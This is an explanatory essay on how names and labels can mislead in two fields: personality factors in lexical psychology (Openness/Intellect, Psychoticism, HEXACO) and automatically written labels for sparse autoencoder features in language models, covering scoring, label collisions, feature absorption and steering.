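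Most lexical studies also use only adjectives. This is sensible in German: *Towards a Taxonomy of Personality Descriptors in German* (Angleitner, Ostendorf and John, 1990) found that almost half of all adjectives could describe personality, but only 8 percent of nouns could. In Filipino, researchers began with 6,900 adjectives. Judges classified 1,297 of them as terms for personality or mental ability, and students picked out 682 as familiar and relevant. According to the *Big Two Supplemental Tables*, the researchers also removed some kinds of terms, including lewd terms, disparaging terms and terms for attractiveness. Each cut is defensible, but another team could easily have made different ones.

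The names also depend on how many factors researchers keep. Saucier and Goldberg compared studies in 13 languages and found some regularities. A single factor contrasts desirable qualities with undesirable ones, much like "good character" in the example with four traits. With two factors, suitable names are "Dynamism" and "Social Propriety". Three factors are broad versions of Extraversion, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, at least when people are rating others. So the word "orderly" might help define a good person, a proper person or a conscientious person, depending on the number of factors. Five factors account for only about a quarter of the variance in such ratings, as *Intimations of a New Paradigm for Lexical Studies in Psychology* points out, and structures with many more factors account for closer to half.

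### Is a dictionary a good place to start?

The best reason to start from a dictionary is that English has a limited number of familiar adjectives for people, so a researcher can use all of them or a fair sample. A psychologist can write any number of questionnaire items, so nobody can tell whether a particular set represents all the possible items fairly, and it is hard to know whether a questionnaire about seven traits has missed an eighth.

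Saucier and Goldberg add that personality is an unusual subject for a science. Physicists no longer base their work on everyday concepts, but people, unlike atoms, talk about one another. A reputation for being generous or lazy is part of what psychologists are trying to understand. Saucier and Goldberg compare everyday ideas about personality to height, weight and age, which a science of physical differences would need along with other concepts. They also say that personality words describe observable qualities, not the causes behind them. On this view, the lexical method can't support the claim that Conscientiousness makes people punctual.

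Jack Block made the best-known case against the lexical approach in 1995. He doubted that words suited to ordinary conversation were good enough for a science, and he argued that the early studies agreed partly because researchers had designed them in ways that favoured agreement. Norman's influential 1963 study used 20 rating scales, four for each of the five factors earlier researchers had found, so it had little chance of finding a sixth. Buss and Craik (1985) had already complained that strict rules for excluding words tended to remove kinds of behaviour central to the field.

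*What are we really measuring?* raises a more recent objection about the ratings, arguing that whether items load on the same factor may depend on whether they share vocabulary. Someone who has agreed to being "tidy" will probably also agree to being "orderly", regardless of how tidy they are. If this happens often, factor analysis is partly recovering the structure of English.

In 1995, Goldberg and Saucier replied to Block by asking for an "empirical comparison of alternative scientific models", as quoted in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*. In their chapter of *The Five-Factor Model of Personality*, they also asked what made Block's own terms, "Ego Resiliency" and "Ego Control", any more theoretical than "Factor I" and "Factor II", and joked that they would ban the word "theoretical" if they ran the world.

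They have a point about the terms, since evidence for a theory doesn't automatically support a label borrowed from it. But their call for a rival model does not answer the complaint that the choice of words affects the factors, because it would affect them even if no rival existed. Saucier's experiment with the 500 adjectives is a better answer because it shows which choices matter. Models are also rarely compared with each other. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* notes that research linking personality to life outcomes nearly always fails to compare their validity, and that this research strengthens the consensus around the existing model.

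McCrae (1994), in *Openness to Experience*, distinguishes a strong form of the lexical hypothesis, in which the dictionary determines what personality includes, from a weak form, in which the dictionary is only a rough guide that researchers should supplement from other sources. Much of the dispute over Factor V is about which form to accept.

### Culture, Intellect or Openness

Early researchers called Factor V "Culture". Goldberg and others later reinterpreted it as "Intellect", while psychologists who worked with questionnaires called a similar factor "Openness to Experience". McCrae describes most of these versions, which show that the researchers were not all studying the same words.

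| Name | Typical words or topics | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Artistically sensitive, intellectual, imaginative, polished | Norman's rating scales |
| Intellect | Intelligent, knowledgeable, analytical, bright | English adjectives, including abilities |
| Intelligence or General Ability | Mostly ability terms, with "creative" and "imaginative" less prominent | German adjectives, including abilities |
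| No agreed name | Critical and mutinous, as opposed to meek and docile | Dutch adjectives, with abilities screened out |
| Conventionality | Conservative and old-fashioned, as opposed to curious, odd and progressive | Phrases based on sampled dictionary pages |
| Openness to Experience | Fantasy, aesthetics, feelings, actions, ideas, values | Questionnaires based on psychological theories |

The Dutch and German results are the clearest evidence that the selection of words can determine a factor's name. The Dutch researchers asked judges to select words for stable personality traits and leave out words for ability, intelligence and skill. No intelligence factor appeared, and McCrae thinks the screening was probably the reason. The German researchers deliberately included ability words and found an ability factor.

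The name "Openness" has a different origin. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae found that measures of imagination, intelligence, openness to change and sensitivity to emotion and art tended to correlate (Oleynick, 2017). They interpreted this using earlier writing on "openness to experience". Their questionnaire, the NEO Personality Inventory, became so popular that the factor is now the O in OCEAN. McCrae gives most of the credit for the term to Richard Coan, whose Experience Inventory was the starting point for the NEO's Openness scales.

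McCrae argues that psychologists should judge a factor's name by whether it suggests what high scorers are like, though lexical researchers may reasonably ask which label best captures the meaning of the adjectives. He thinks "Intellect" is a poor name for Factor V. Goldberg's Intellect scale correlated at only 0.27 with scores on a vocabulary test. *Updating Norman's "Adequate Taxonomy"*, a study of 498 adults, found that Factor V and general intelligence were separate factors. Words like "logical" and "foresighted", which expert judges had assigned to Factor V, loaded on Conscientiousness. The name "Intellect" also doesn't suggest that high scorers are easier to hypnotise and more likely to seek thrills and believe in the paranormal.

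In one analysis, McCrae made two scales, each of seven adjectives or adjective pairs. The Intellect scale used words such as "analytical" and "perceptive", and the other used words like "original", "daring" and "prefer variety". The two scales correlated at 0.54 to 0.65. He compared how well they predicted ten other measures, including education, creativity and artistic interests. Among men, the average correlation was 0.34 for the Intellect scale and 0.37 for the other. Among women, for whom two of the measures were missing, the averages were 0.35 and 0.45. When acquaintances supplied the ratings, the averages were 0.23 and 0.26.

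McCrae concludes that a researcher can measure Factor V quite well without any words for intellect, which seems right. However, the Intellect scale also contained "curious", "imaginative", "creative" and "cultured", so it did not measure cleverness alone. Most of the ten measures concerned creativity, artistic taste, sensation seeking or openness itself, which the scale without intellect words ought to predict well. Acquaintances' ratings of intellect predicted years of education significantly better than the other scale did, with a correlation of 0.24 against 0.15. Including more intelligence tests and school marks among the measures might have favoured "Intellect", so choosing what a factor should predict raises the same difficulty as choosing the words.

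He also factored 24 measures together and found six factors, using data from 85 people, which he admits is a small sample. NEO Openness loaded 0.84 on the fifth factor, and the version of Factor V with many intellect words loaded 0.64. Vocabulary and years of education formed the sixth. Calling the fifth factor "Intellect" would be confusing at best, because the same analysis has a separate factor for intelligence.

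### Traits without adjectives

In "Traits and trait names" (1990), McCrae argued that everyday vocabulary covers Openness poorly. English has no single adjective for someone who prefers variety, has broad interests or is sensitive to beauty. If these differences matter as much as McCrae thinks, the missing words count against the lexical hypothesis, which holds that important differences become words.

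Saucier answered that English does have words for the core of the factor. Oleynick reports that Saucier found "imaginative", "creative" and "original" to be among the best and most specific markers of Factor V, and proposed renaming it "Imagination". This name avoids equating the factor with intelligence and still defines it by words found in the dictionary. In 1994, Paul Trapnell pointed to the liberal views of high scorers, which neither "Intellect" nor "Imagination" suggests. McCrae cites this in support of "Openness", along with evidence that high scorers tend to blur the boundaries between dreams and waking life or between one feeling and another.

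A later study, *Psycho-lexically based Openness to Experience*, partly supports each side. Researchers picked 113 items from a list of trait terms to represent the NEO's six facets of Openness. The resulting scales correlated well with the NEO's own, so ordinary vocabulary has more words for Openness than McCrae suggested. But a factor analysis did not recover the six facets. The researchers also chose the words to represent Openness, so their results don't show that these words would form a factor in an unselected list.

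Saucier and Goldberg find no agreed core for Factor V across languages. They say only that one factor usually includes intellect, imagination or unconventionality, and they suspect that all three are more valued in modern individualistic societies. McCrae mentions that no clear Factor V emerged in Hungarian, but according to Saucier, a factor resembling Intellect did appear there when the researchers kept six factors instead of five. Many psychologists now write "Openness/Intellect", which avoids choosing between the two names. The 2025 review *Openness/Intellect* still describes the controversies as unresolved.

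### How a name changes the next questionnaire

Once a factor has a name, researchers write new items to match it. Suppose a scale has two items about cleverness and two about love of novelty. The two qualities are uncorrelated, and each item correlates at 0.7 with the quality it measures. The total score then correlates at 0.57 with each quality, so neither name fits the scale better.

Suppose a psychologist calls a four-item scale "Intellect" and adds six more items about cleverness. The new total correlates at 0.90 with cleverness and only 0.23 with love of novelty, so the name has become accurate. If a rival called the same four items "Openness" and added six about novelty, that name would become equally accurate, and the two finished scales would correlate at just 0.46. Each psychologist would then have good evidence that the name fits the finished scale, but this evidence would be very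 little help in judging whether it was the right name for the original four items.

McCrae describes a Hong Kong study by Michelle Yik and Michael Bond for which Goldberg supplied adjectives for Intellect and McCrae supplied adjectives for the other parts of Openness. When 389 students gave ratings on the Chinese translations, Intellect and Openness came out as separate factors. McCrae then reanalysed data from 64 Chinese students who had also taken the NEO. The Openness adjectives loaded 0.82 on the same factor as NEO Openness, while the Intellect adjectives loaded 0.47 on that factor and 0.63 on Conscientiousness. Two researchers with different names in mind had chosen the adjectives, and this alone would tend to produce two clusters, though intellect and openness may really be more distinct in Hong Kong.

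The choice of items can also affect conclusions years later. When Costa and McCrae developed the NEO, they left out some of the more eccentric and bizarre material in Coan's questionnaire. Other researchers then suggested that Openness might be irrelevant to personality disorders, which McCrae calls ironic. A reader who knew only the factor's name could not have told that Costa and McCrae had removed some of the items most likely to show a connection.

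An everyday word can also attract the wrong items. The psychiatrist Ernest Hartmann wrote a questionnaire about whether people have "thick" or "thin" boundaries in their minds. Following the metaphor, he even included an item about liking heavy, solid clothing. The questionnaire's total score correlated at 0.66 with NEO Openness, which is high for two questionnaires developed separately and taken seven years apart. But a group of items like "I am a very open person" had almost no relation to Openness and was most strongly related to warmth. People who call themselves open often mean that they talk freely about themselves. McCrae acknowledges that his preferred name, "Openness", is easily misunderstood in this way, just as "Intellect" is easily confused with intelligence.

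### Psychoticism

A name borrowed from medicine can do more harm, because it implies a diagnosis. In 1975 Hans and Sybil Eysenck published a questionnaire with a scale called "Psychoticism". Respondents answer questions such as whether they would take drugs with strange or dangerous effects, worry about debts, care about good manners or consider marriage out of date. A few items concern suspicion of other people, but most seem to be about recklessness, coldness and disregard for convention.

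Hans Eysenck named the factor Psychoticism because he believed that a tendency towards psychosis varies across the whole population, with most people low on it and patients with schizophrenia or manic depression near the top. This theory predicted that psychotic patients would have unusually high scores, and that healthy people with high scores would be more likely to become psychotic later.

The evidence gave the predictions little support. Patients tended to score higher than the general public, but prisoners and drug users often scored as high or higher. Marvin Zuckerman argued that the scale was more closely related to psychopathy, a callous and antisocial personality, than to psychosis. He and his colleagues preferred the name "impulsive unsocialized sensation seeking". In 1994 Loren Chapman, Jean Chapman and Thomas Kwapil reported a ten-year follow-up in which people with high scores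 had not developed psychosis more often than a comparison group.

Eysenck could explain the prisoners' scores because he thought psychopathy and psychosis shared an inherited predisposition. The follow-up is harder to explain away, although psychosis is so rare that a study would need many participants to detect a modest increase in risk. Zuckerman's alternative name is safer because it stays close to the items. But it also suggests fewer predictions, and a psychologist who had used it from the start might never have followed up high scorers for signs of psychosis. The original name was useful to the extent that it led to this test. The damage came from people treating the scale as a measure of psychotic tendencies before anyone had the results.

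### Honesty and humility

Renaming factors cannot add a dimension that the analysis missed. In 2004 Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues compared lexical studies in seven languages and reported six recurring factors instead of five. The sixth, "Honesty-Humility", contrasts words like "sincere" and "modest" with "greedy", "sly" and "boastful". Their model is called HEXACO, after the initials of its factors, with X for Extraversion.

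There had been signs of it earlier. The Hungarian researchers had labelled their fifth factor "Integrity" and found Intellect only as a sixth. Saucier and Goldberg also describe an alternative pattern, seen in Italian and Hungarian, in which Agreeableness splits into two large factors. Once several languages showed something similar, it was much less plausible to treat Integrity as a peculiarity of Hungarian, as someone who insisted on five factors, with Intellect as the fifth, could have done before.

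HEXACO also uses old names for somewhat different content. *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* compares the six factors with the Big Five and finds that Honesty-Humility is moderately related to Big Five Agreeableness, though much of its content lies outside the Big Five. HEXACO's Agreeableness resembles a mixture of Big Five Agreeableness and Emotional Stability. This creates a risk of jingle. If one researcher finds that agreeable people cheat less and another finds that they don't, the reason may be that they used different models.

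### How often names and items disagree

These disputes involve a few famous scales that psychologists have examined for decades. To find out how common mismatches are elsewhere, Wulff and Mata used a language model to compare names with items in 459 scales from the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection. The scales had 4,452 items and 277 distinct labels.

They further trained a model on 200,000 pairs of personality items, then used it to turn each item and label into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. They represented each scale by the average of its item embeddings and used cosine similarity to measure how close any two scales or labels were in meaning. Two scales with similar labels but dissimilar items were a candidate for jingle, and two with similar items but dissimilar labels were a candidate for jangle.

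This requires deciding what counts as similar. Wulff and Mata reasoned that if there were five equally common constructs, about 80 percent of pairs would be different, so they treated the least similar 80 percent of pairs as different. With 100 such constructs, about 1 percent of pairs would be the same, so they treated the most similar 1 percent as the same. They call these thresholds arbitrary but principled. Other thresholds change the number of candidates, but the ratio of jingle to jangle changes little.

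The 459 scales form 105,111 pairs, of which 340 were jingle candidates and 164 were jangle candidates, about half a percent in total. But 129 of the 277 constructs appeared in at least one jingle candidate. Most of the jingle candidates were pairs with near-synonymous names, and only about 6 percent were scales for the same construct in different questionnaires. "Friendliness" and "amiability", for example, are close in meaning, but one scale is about irritability and the other is about sociability.

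In most of the jangle candidates, the two scales had some items in common. A "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale shared seven items, including one about following a schedule. Their scores would correlate partly because people were answering the same questions twice. Many other candidates involved "neuroticism" or "emotional stability", and some of these may only reflect the habit of naming one dimension from opposite ends.

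Wulff and Mata also ranked all the labels by how close they were to each scale's items. Only 244 of the 459 scales had one of their five closest labels. For the other 215, the existing label ranked about 47th on average. When Wulff and Mata grouped the scales into 68 clusters and reassigned the labels, 375 scales got one of their five closest labels, and the number of jingle and jangle candidates fell to 228. Some candidates remained partly because of the trade-off between the two errors.

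A label ranked 47th is not necessarily wrong, since the collection contains many near-synonyms and the model may misjudge a single word like "warmth" without context. The embeddings contain information about how people answer. For scales whose items the model had not seen in training, its predictions of how strongly scores would be related had an average correlation of 0.63 with the actual figures. This result could support the lexical hypothesis, if it means that language reflects how people differ, or the hypothesis's critics, if it means that people's answers follow the wording of the questions.

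The method also compares words only with other words. It would probably flag the Psychoticism scale, because questions about manners and debt are far in meaning from psychosis, but not an "Intellect" scale made of words like "intelligent" and "knowledgeable", even though scores on Goldberg's were only weakly related to scores on vocabulary tests.

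## How sparse autoencoder features are labelled and where the labels fail

Wulff and Mata could check a scale's label against the items a psychologist had written for it, but an SAE feature comes only with the texts that activate it. Automatic labels are often good enough to help a researcher find a feature worth studying, but the usual way of scoring them misses several kinds of mistake.

### What an SAE computes

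From the model's activity at one token, x, an SAE computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is a direction for detecting the feature and bᵢ is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Suppose e is (0.6, 0.8) and b is −1. An activity of (2, 1) gives 1.2 + 0.8 − 1, so the strength is 1. An activity of (1, 0) gives −0.4, which the formula turns into zero, so the feature is inactive. The SAE then rebuilds the activity by adding up the features' directions d, as before, along with a constant c:

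x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training looks for the numbers that make the following as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets how much it counts. (Without the length ‖dᵢ‖, training could shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.)

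In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used these equations to train SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activity accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance. About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning that no token in a sample of 10 million activated them.

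Each feature thus has two directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the first, e, as reading from the model's activity and the second, d, as writing to it. The equations allow the two to concern different subjects, so a label can be right about one and wrong about the other.

### Writing and scoring a label

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model write explanations for individual neurons in another, GPT-2. Later that year Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to SAE features in a one-layer model, and Templeton and colleagues then did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet.

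The procedure has changed little since. A program runs a large body of text through the model and the SAE and records how strongly each feature is active on every token. It then collects the passages that activate each feature most, sometimes with a few weaker ones. For example, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) searched 2 million tokens and kept 15 passages per feature, including the ten strongest, with ten tokens of context on either side. A language model reads the passages and writes a short label, such as "mentions of coffee and related terms".

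Another language model, the judge, then tests the label. In early versions, the judge estimated how strongly the feature would activate on each token, and the score was the correlation between its estimates and the actual activations. In detection scoring, which is simpler, the judge reads the label and some new passages and predicts which ones activate the feature.

Suppose the label is "coffee" and the judge gets 20 passages. Ten activate the feature, and the other ten are picked at random from text that does not. The judge marks nine of the first ten and one of the others as matching the label. It is right about 18 of the 20 passages, so the detection score is 0.90. Guessing would score about 0.50.

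Now suppose the label had been "drinks". Random passages seldom mention drinks of any kind, so the judge would probably give the same answers, and "drinks" would also score 0.90. The difference would show only if the inactive passages were harder. If five of them were about tea or wine, the judge would wrongly say "yes" to those too. The score for "drinks" would fall to 13 out of 20, or 0.65, while "coffee" would keep its 0.90. According to McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, Ma and colleagues had already described this bias in 2025 and proposed using inactive passages that resemble the active ones. (And as the labels for networks with random weights showed, even a deserved high score is no proof that the model learned anything.)

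Researchers can label features better by hand. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. Templeton and colleagues found that similar bugs in C and Scheme also activated it, but misspellings in English prose did not. Division by zero activated it too, so "typos in code" was too narrow, and they settled on "code error". They then set the feature to a high value on correct code, and the model output a false error message. When they set it to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted what the program would have printed without the bug.

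Nobody can examine millions of features this carefully. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *DECODE* that studies typically inspect around a hundred by hand. Language models write and score the labels for the rest, so errors that both the labelling and scoring models are prone to may go unnoticed.

### One label, many features

McCann studied how often different features share the same label, a problem that would remain even if every label were accurate. Samuel Marks and colleagues had published expert-written labels for features of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. McCann found only 235 distinct labels among 722 features, and 82 percent of the features shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" belonged to 101 features, spread over 18 combinations of layer and component.

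McCann measures how much information is lost when features share a label, using bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Picking out one feature from 722 takes log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits. If n features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs another log₂ n bits. The label "plural nouns" is shared by 101 features, which leaves log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits, so the label supplies only 2.84. A label that belongs to a single feature supplies all 9.50. Averaged over the 722 features, the label supplies 6.65 bits, or 70 percent of what a reader would need to identify the feature.

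Features already have serial numbers, so labels don't need to identify them uniquely. Anyone who looks up a feature also knows its layer, which would supply some of the information missing from the label. The loss matters when someone writes that a model "uses its plural-noun feature" to choose a verb, because a reader can't tell which of the 101 features the author tested or whether the other 100 would have behaved the same way. The experts often knew of differences, and wrote in their notes that some of the "plural nouns" features were active in algebra, some in scientific writing and some in several languages. A researcher who searches the labels will not find this information.

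Detection scores can't reveal the problem because they are calculated from one feature at a time. If "plural nouns" scores 0.95 for one feature, it may score equally well for all the others. McCann proposes a discrimination score instead. For each feature, a program finds k neighbours, the other features that are active on the most similar sets of texts. For each neighbour, it draws m pairs of texts, with one text that activates only the original feature and one that activates only the neighbour. The judge reads the original feature's label and rates how likely each text is to activate that feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that does activate it gets the higher rating.

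With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the judge would compare 32 pairs. Suppose a feature is active on reviews of cafés and its neighbours are active on text about coffee farming, coffee machines and so on. Given the label "coffee", the judge would have to guess and would get about 16 pairs right, so the label would score about 0.5. The label "reviews of cafés" might score close to 1.

McCann also suggests an easier correction, dividing the detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.95 / 101, or about 0.009. This seems much less useful, because the result would fall whenever somebody labelled more features, and a labeller could restore it by adding a different meaningless word to each label. The discrimination score does not have this weakness, but McCann has not yet tried it on real features.

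The figure of 70 percent also comes from an unusual sample. Marks and colleagues were studying circuits, which are groups of features that together account for most of a model's performance on a particular task, and they looked at only a few narrow tasks. The most common labels concern singular and plural nouns, the verbs that go with them, and the words "he" and "she". Researchers who select features for their part in choosing between "is" and "are" will find many that respond to plurals. McCann acknowledges that labels repeat more in Gemma largely because more of its features came from one area of meaning. A random sample of 722 features would probably have far fewer repeats, but a whole dictionary might have more, because many times more features share the available phrases. The study shows that experts give closely related features the same label, but it doesn't establish how often this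 happens in a typical dictionary.

The best evidence so far suggests that automatic labels don't repeat word for word more often than the experts' labels did, though McCann expects automatic labels to repeat even more. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested Anthropic's claims about SAEs on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using automatic labels from the public website Neuronpedia. They found more than 150 features with labels that mentioned coffee across the model's 32 layers, and they report only three with exactly the same label. Automatic labels are often longer than the experts' labels, which averaged three words, and longer labels repeat less.

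The extra words do not necessarily help, though. One layer had five coffee features with different labels, including "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each label, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the café feature. They compared how active the five features were on each list, after adjusting for their overall strength. The matching feature was the most active on only two of the five lists, and it came fourth on the list for "cultural significance".

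The test used only ten phrases per label, and the researchers chose the phrases themselves. Still, someone trying to steer the model toward coffee culture could easily have picked the wrong feature by relying on the labels. This is the jangle fallacy, whereas treating the 101 "plural nouns" features as one thing would be the jingle fallacy. A labelling program that avoids repeating labels may only replace the risk of the jingle fallacy with the risk of the jangle fallacy.

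### Labels written from the strongest activations

The three features labelled "references to coffee" behaved differently. The one in layer 29 was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about a funeral at which five people "lowered the", and it went on to write about a coffin. When they suppressed the feature, the model wrote words like "casket" instead. A feature labelled as being about Morocco was similarly active on "morsel" and "morals".

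Mistakes like this are hard to avoid if the labeller sees only the strongest examples. People write about coffee much more often than about coffins, so the passages the labeller saw may well not have mentioned coffins, and "references to coffee" would then be a sensible summary of them. Kim and colleagues class this error as "missed syntax", in which the labeller describes a shared topic but overlooks shared spelling or grammar.

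Other labels in the Llama dictionaries were misleading in different ways. A feature labelled "References to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on a photographer's exposure settings. Another, labelled "References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison". The most extreme case was a feature labelled as being about climate change, which was active on 96.67 percent of all tokens, though only a tiny share of those can be about climate change.

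Ronge and colleagues searched for examples instead of taking a random sample, so their results can't be used to calculate an error rate. They also found labels that worked well. A feature labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" was active on suitable words, and strengthening it made the model write a sad continuation of "The best thing that ever happened to me was". Their main coffee feature was active on coffee in English, German and Japanese.

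Templeton and colleagues had already seen labels become less accurate as activations weaken. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about a thousand activating texts for each of four features matched the feature's label. The strongest activations of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. This did not worry them much, because strong activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. That is a fair defence of the label "Golden Gate Bridge", which is at least roughly right about the weaker cases. It is a much weaker defence of the climate feature's label, which is uninformative for nearly all of that feature's activations.

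The labels discussed so far were too narrow, because the feature was also active on texts they did not cover. A label can also be too broad, when the feature is inactive on some of the texts the label covers. Studying only the texts that activate the feature would not reveal this, even if all of them fit the label. Tian and colleagues call the relevant property of a feature its sensitivity, defined as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that activate it.

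To measure a feature's sensitivity, they showed a language model the 15 passages that activate the feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. They left out the feature's label because including automatic labels in early trials had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They think this happened because the labels were sometimes too general.

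They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 were active on at most a fifth. People who did not know where the texts came from judged 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate the feature, and 83 percent of texts that did, to be indistinguishable from the feature's real examples. Badly written texts therefore probably explain few of the failures.

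Six percent of well-scored features may be an underestimate, because the features Tian and colleagues kept may have been simpler than average. They started with 10,000 features and dropped nearly four-fifths of them, either because too few passages activated the feature or because the feature was inactive on shortened versions of its own examples. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries.

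One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. David Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 as a feature for a general topic, like mathematics, becoming inactive whenever a feature for a more specific topic, like algebra, is active. The penalty in the SAE's training favors this. Suppose the model represents an algebra problem as m + a, where m and a are perpendicular directions of length 1 for mathematics and algebra. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs a strength of 1 on both, so the penalty is 2λ. An SAE could instead learn an algebra feature of length 1 that points along m + a. This feature needs a strength of √2 to rebuild the same activity, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. The rebuilt activity is equally accurate, but only if the mathematics feature stays inactive on algebra.

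The correct label for that feature would be "mathematics, except algebra". A labeller given only activating passages would produce "mathematics", because none of the passages would show that algebra was missing. Kim and colleagues describe a messier version in which two features divide the vocabulary of mathematics between them with no discernible boundary, and each looks fine when examined alone. An ordinary detection score would rarely reveal either problem, because few of the randomly chosen inactive passages would be about mathematics. Someone who used a "harmful requests" feature as an alarm could therefore miss a whole category of harmful requests, even if the feature's label had an excellent score.

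### What activates a feature and what it does

All these labels describe when a feature is active, but people often use features to change what a model does. A feature's effect on the output can differ from what activates it, as with the neuron discussed above that pushed Llama towards the word "John". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes another example, a feature that was active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Strengthening it made the model more likely to write about war. Neither description is complete, but together they suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

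Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of writing labels from a feature's effect on the output. The cheaper way uses only the weights of the model and the SAE. A language model ends its computation by multiplying its activity by a table U, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary. Applying U directly to the feature's writing direction d, after the model's usual rescaling, gives a score for each token:

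w = U · rescaled(d)

The feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. A language model writes a label from 50 of each. The other method strengthens the feature while the model being studied processes 32 random prompts, then gives the labeller the tokens whose scores changed most.

They compared these labels with ordinary ones on thousands of SAE features and neurons from four models. In one test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the other test, a judge read a label and three sets of text written by the model being studied, one with the labelled feature strengthened and two with random features strengthened. The judge had to pick the set that matched the label.

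Ordinary labels did better on the first test and output-based labels did better on the second, with the largest gaps reaching 15 to 30 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since each kind did better on the test that most resembled how it was made, but it does show that the two kinds contain different information. Labels based on both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests, so there seems little reason to use only one kind.

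However, output-based labels will not suit every feature. Liu and Deng looked for features that promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", and found that only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met their criteria. The exact share means little because the thresholds were a matter of judgment, but the features that passed did have the expected effect. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, setting a passing feature to zero changed the score of its top token more than setting a comparable feature to zero. Many of the remaining features may affect the output only indirectly, for example by changing which earlier words the model draws on, and a list of promoted tokens would describe those features poorly.

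The same gap appears when researchers choose features for steering. They usually rank features by how closely their activity correlates with a behaviour, then steer with the top-ranked ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses a minimal example to show why this can fail. In the example, two numbers in a model's activity are always equal unless someone intervenes, and the output depends only on the second. The first number then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect. Ordinary text can't reveal this, because the two numbers differ only under intervention.

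A researcher with access to the model's weights can estimate the effect of an intervention directly. If Δ is the change that the intervention makes to the activity, and ∇F is the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the output to each number in the activity, then the approximate effect is the average of

Δ · ∇F

over the prompts. Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with predictions from linear probes, which extrapolate from the association between activity and output in ordinary text. They used four models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. When they set single features to zero, the gradient estimate correctly predicted whether the right answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97 percent of cases. The probes managed 17 to 35 percent.

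The probes did worse than a coin toss partly because they read the activity only at the end of the prompt and often predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. The gradient works for small changes, but it became unreliable for most features when the researchers steered at five times the strongest activation they had observed.

A feature's rank can be a poor guide to the effect of deleting it. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Deleting the feature that ranked first for this kind of question hardly changed the probability, while deleting the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it is an illustration and not a typical case. Still, a label such as "knowledge of national languages" might have fitted the top feature's activity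 perfectly and been no use for predicting the effect of deleting it.

### The steering grid

Researchers often check a label by strengthening its feature and reading what the model writes. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for instance, the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature passed this check: when it was set to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to claim that it was the bridge. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, object that such a check usually covers one feature at one strength. They propose a grid whose columns are different strengths, both positive and negative. Its rows are the feature alone, the feature with related ones, and random directions that disturb the model's activity by the same amount.

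Ronge and colleagues had already found signs that steering strength matters. When they strengthened a "tennis" feature slightly, the sport Llama named as its favourite changed from baseball to soccer, and it wrote about tennis only when they doubled that strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct. They had labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it often opened with remarks like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They then asked the model eight questions such as "Are you sentient?" and collected 12 answers to each question at each steering strength.

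| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers with intact text |
|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0% |

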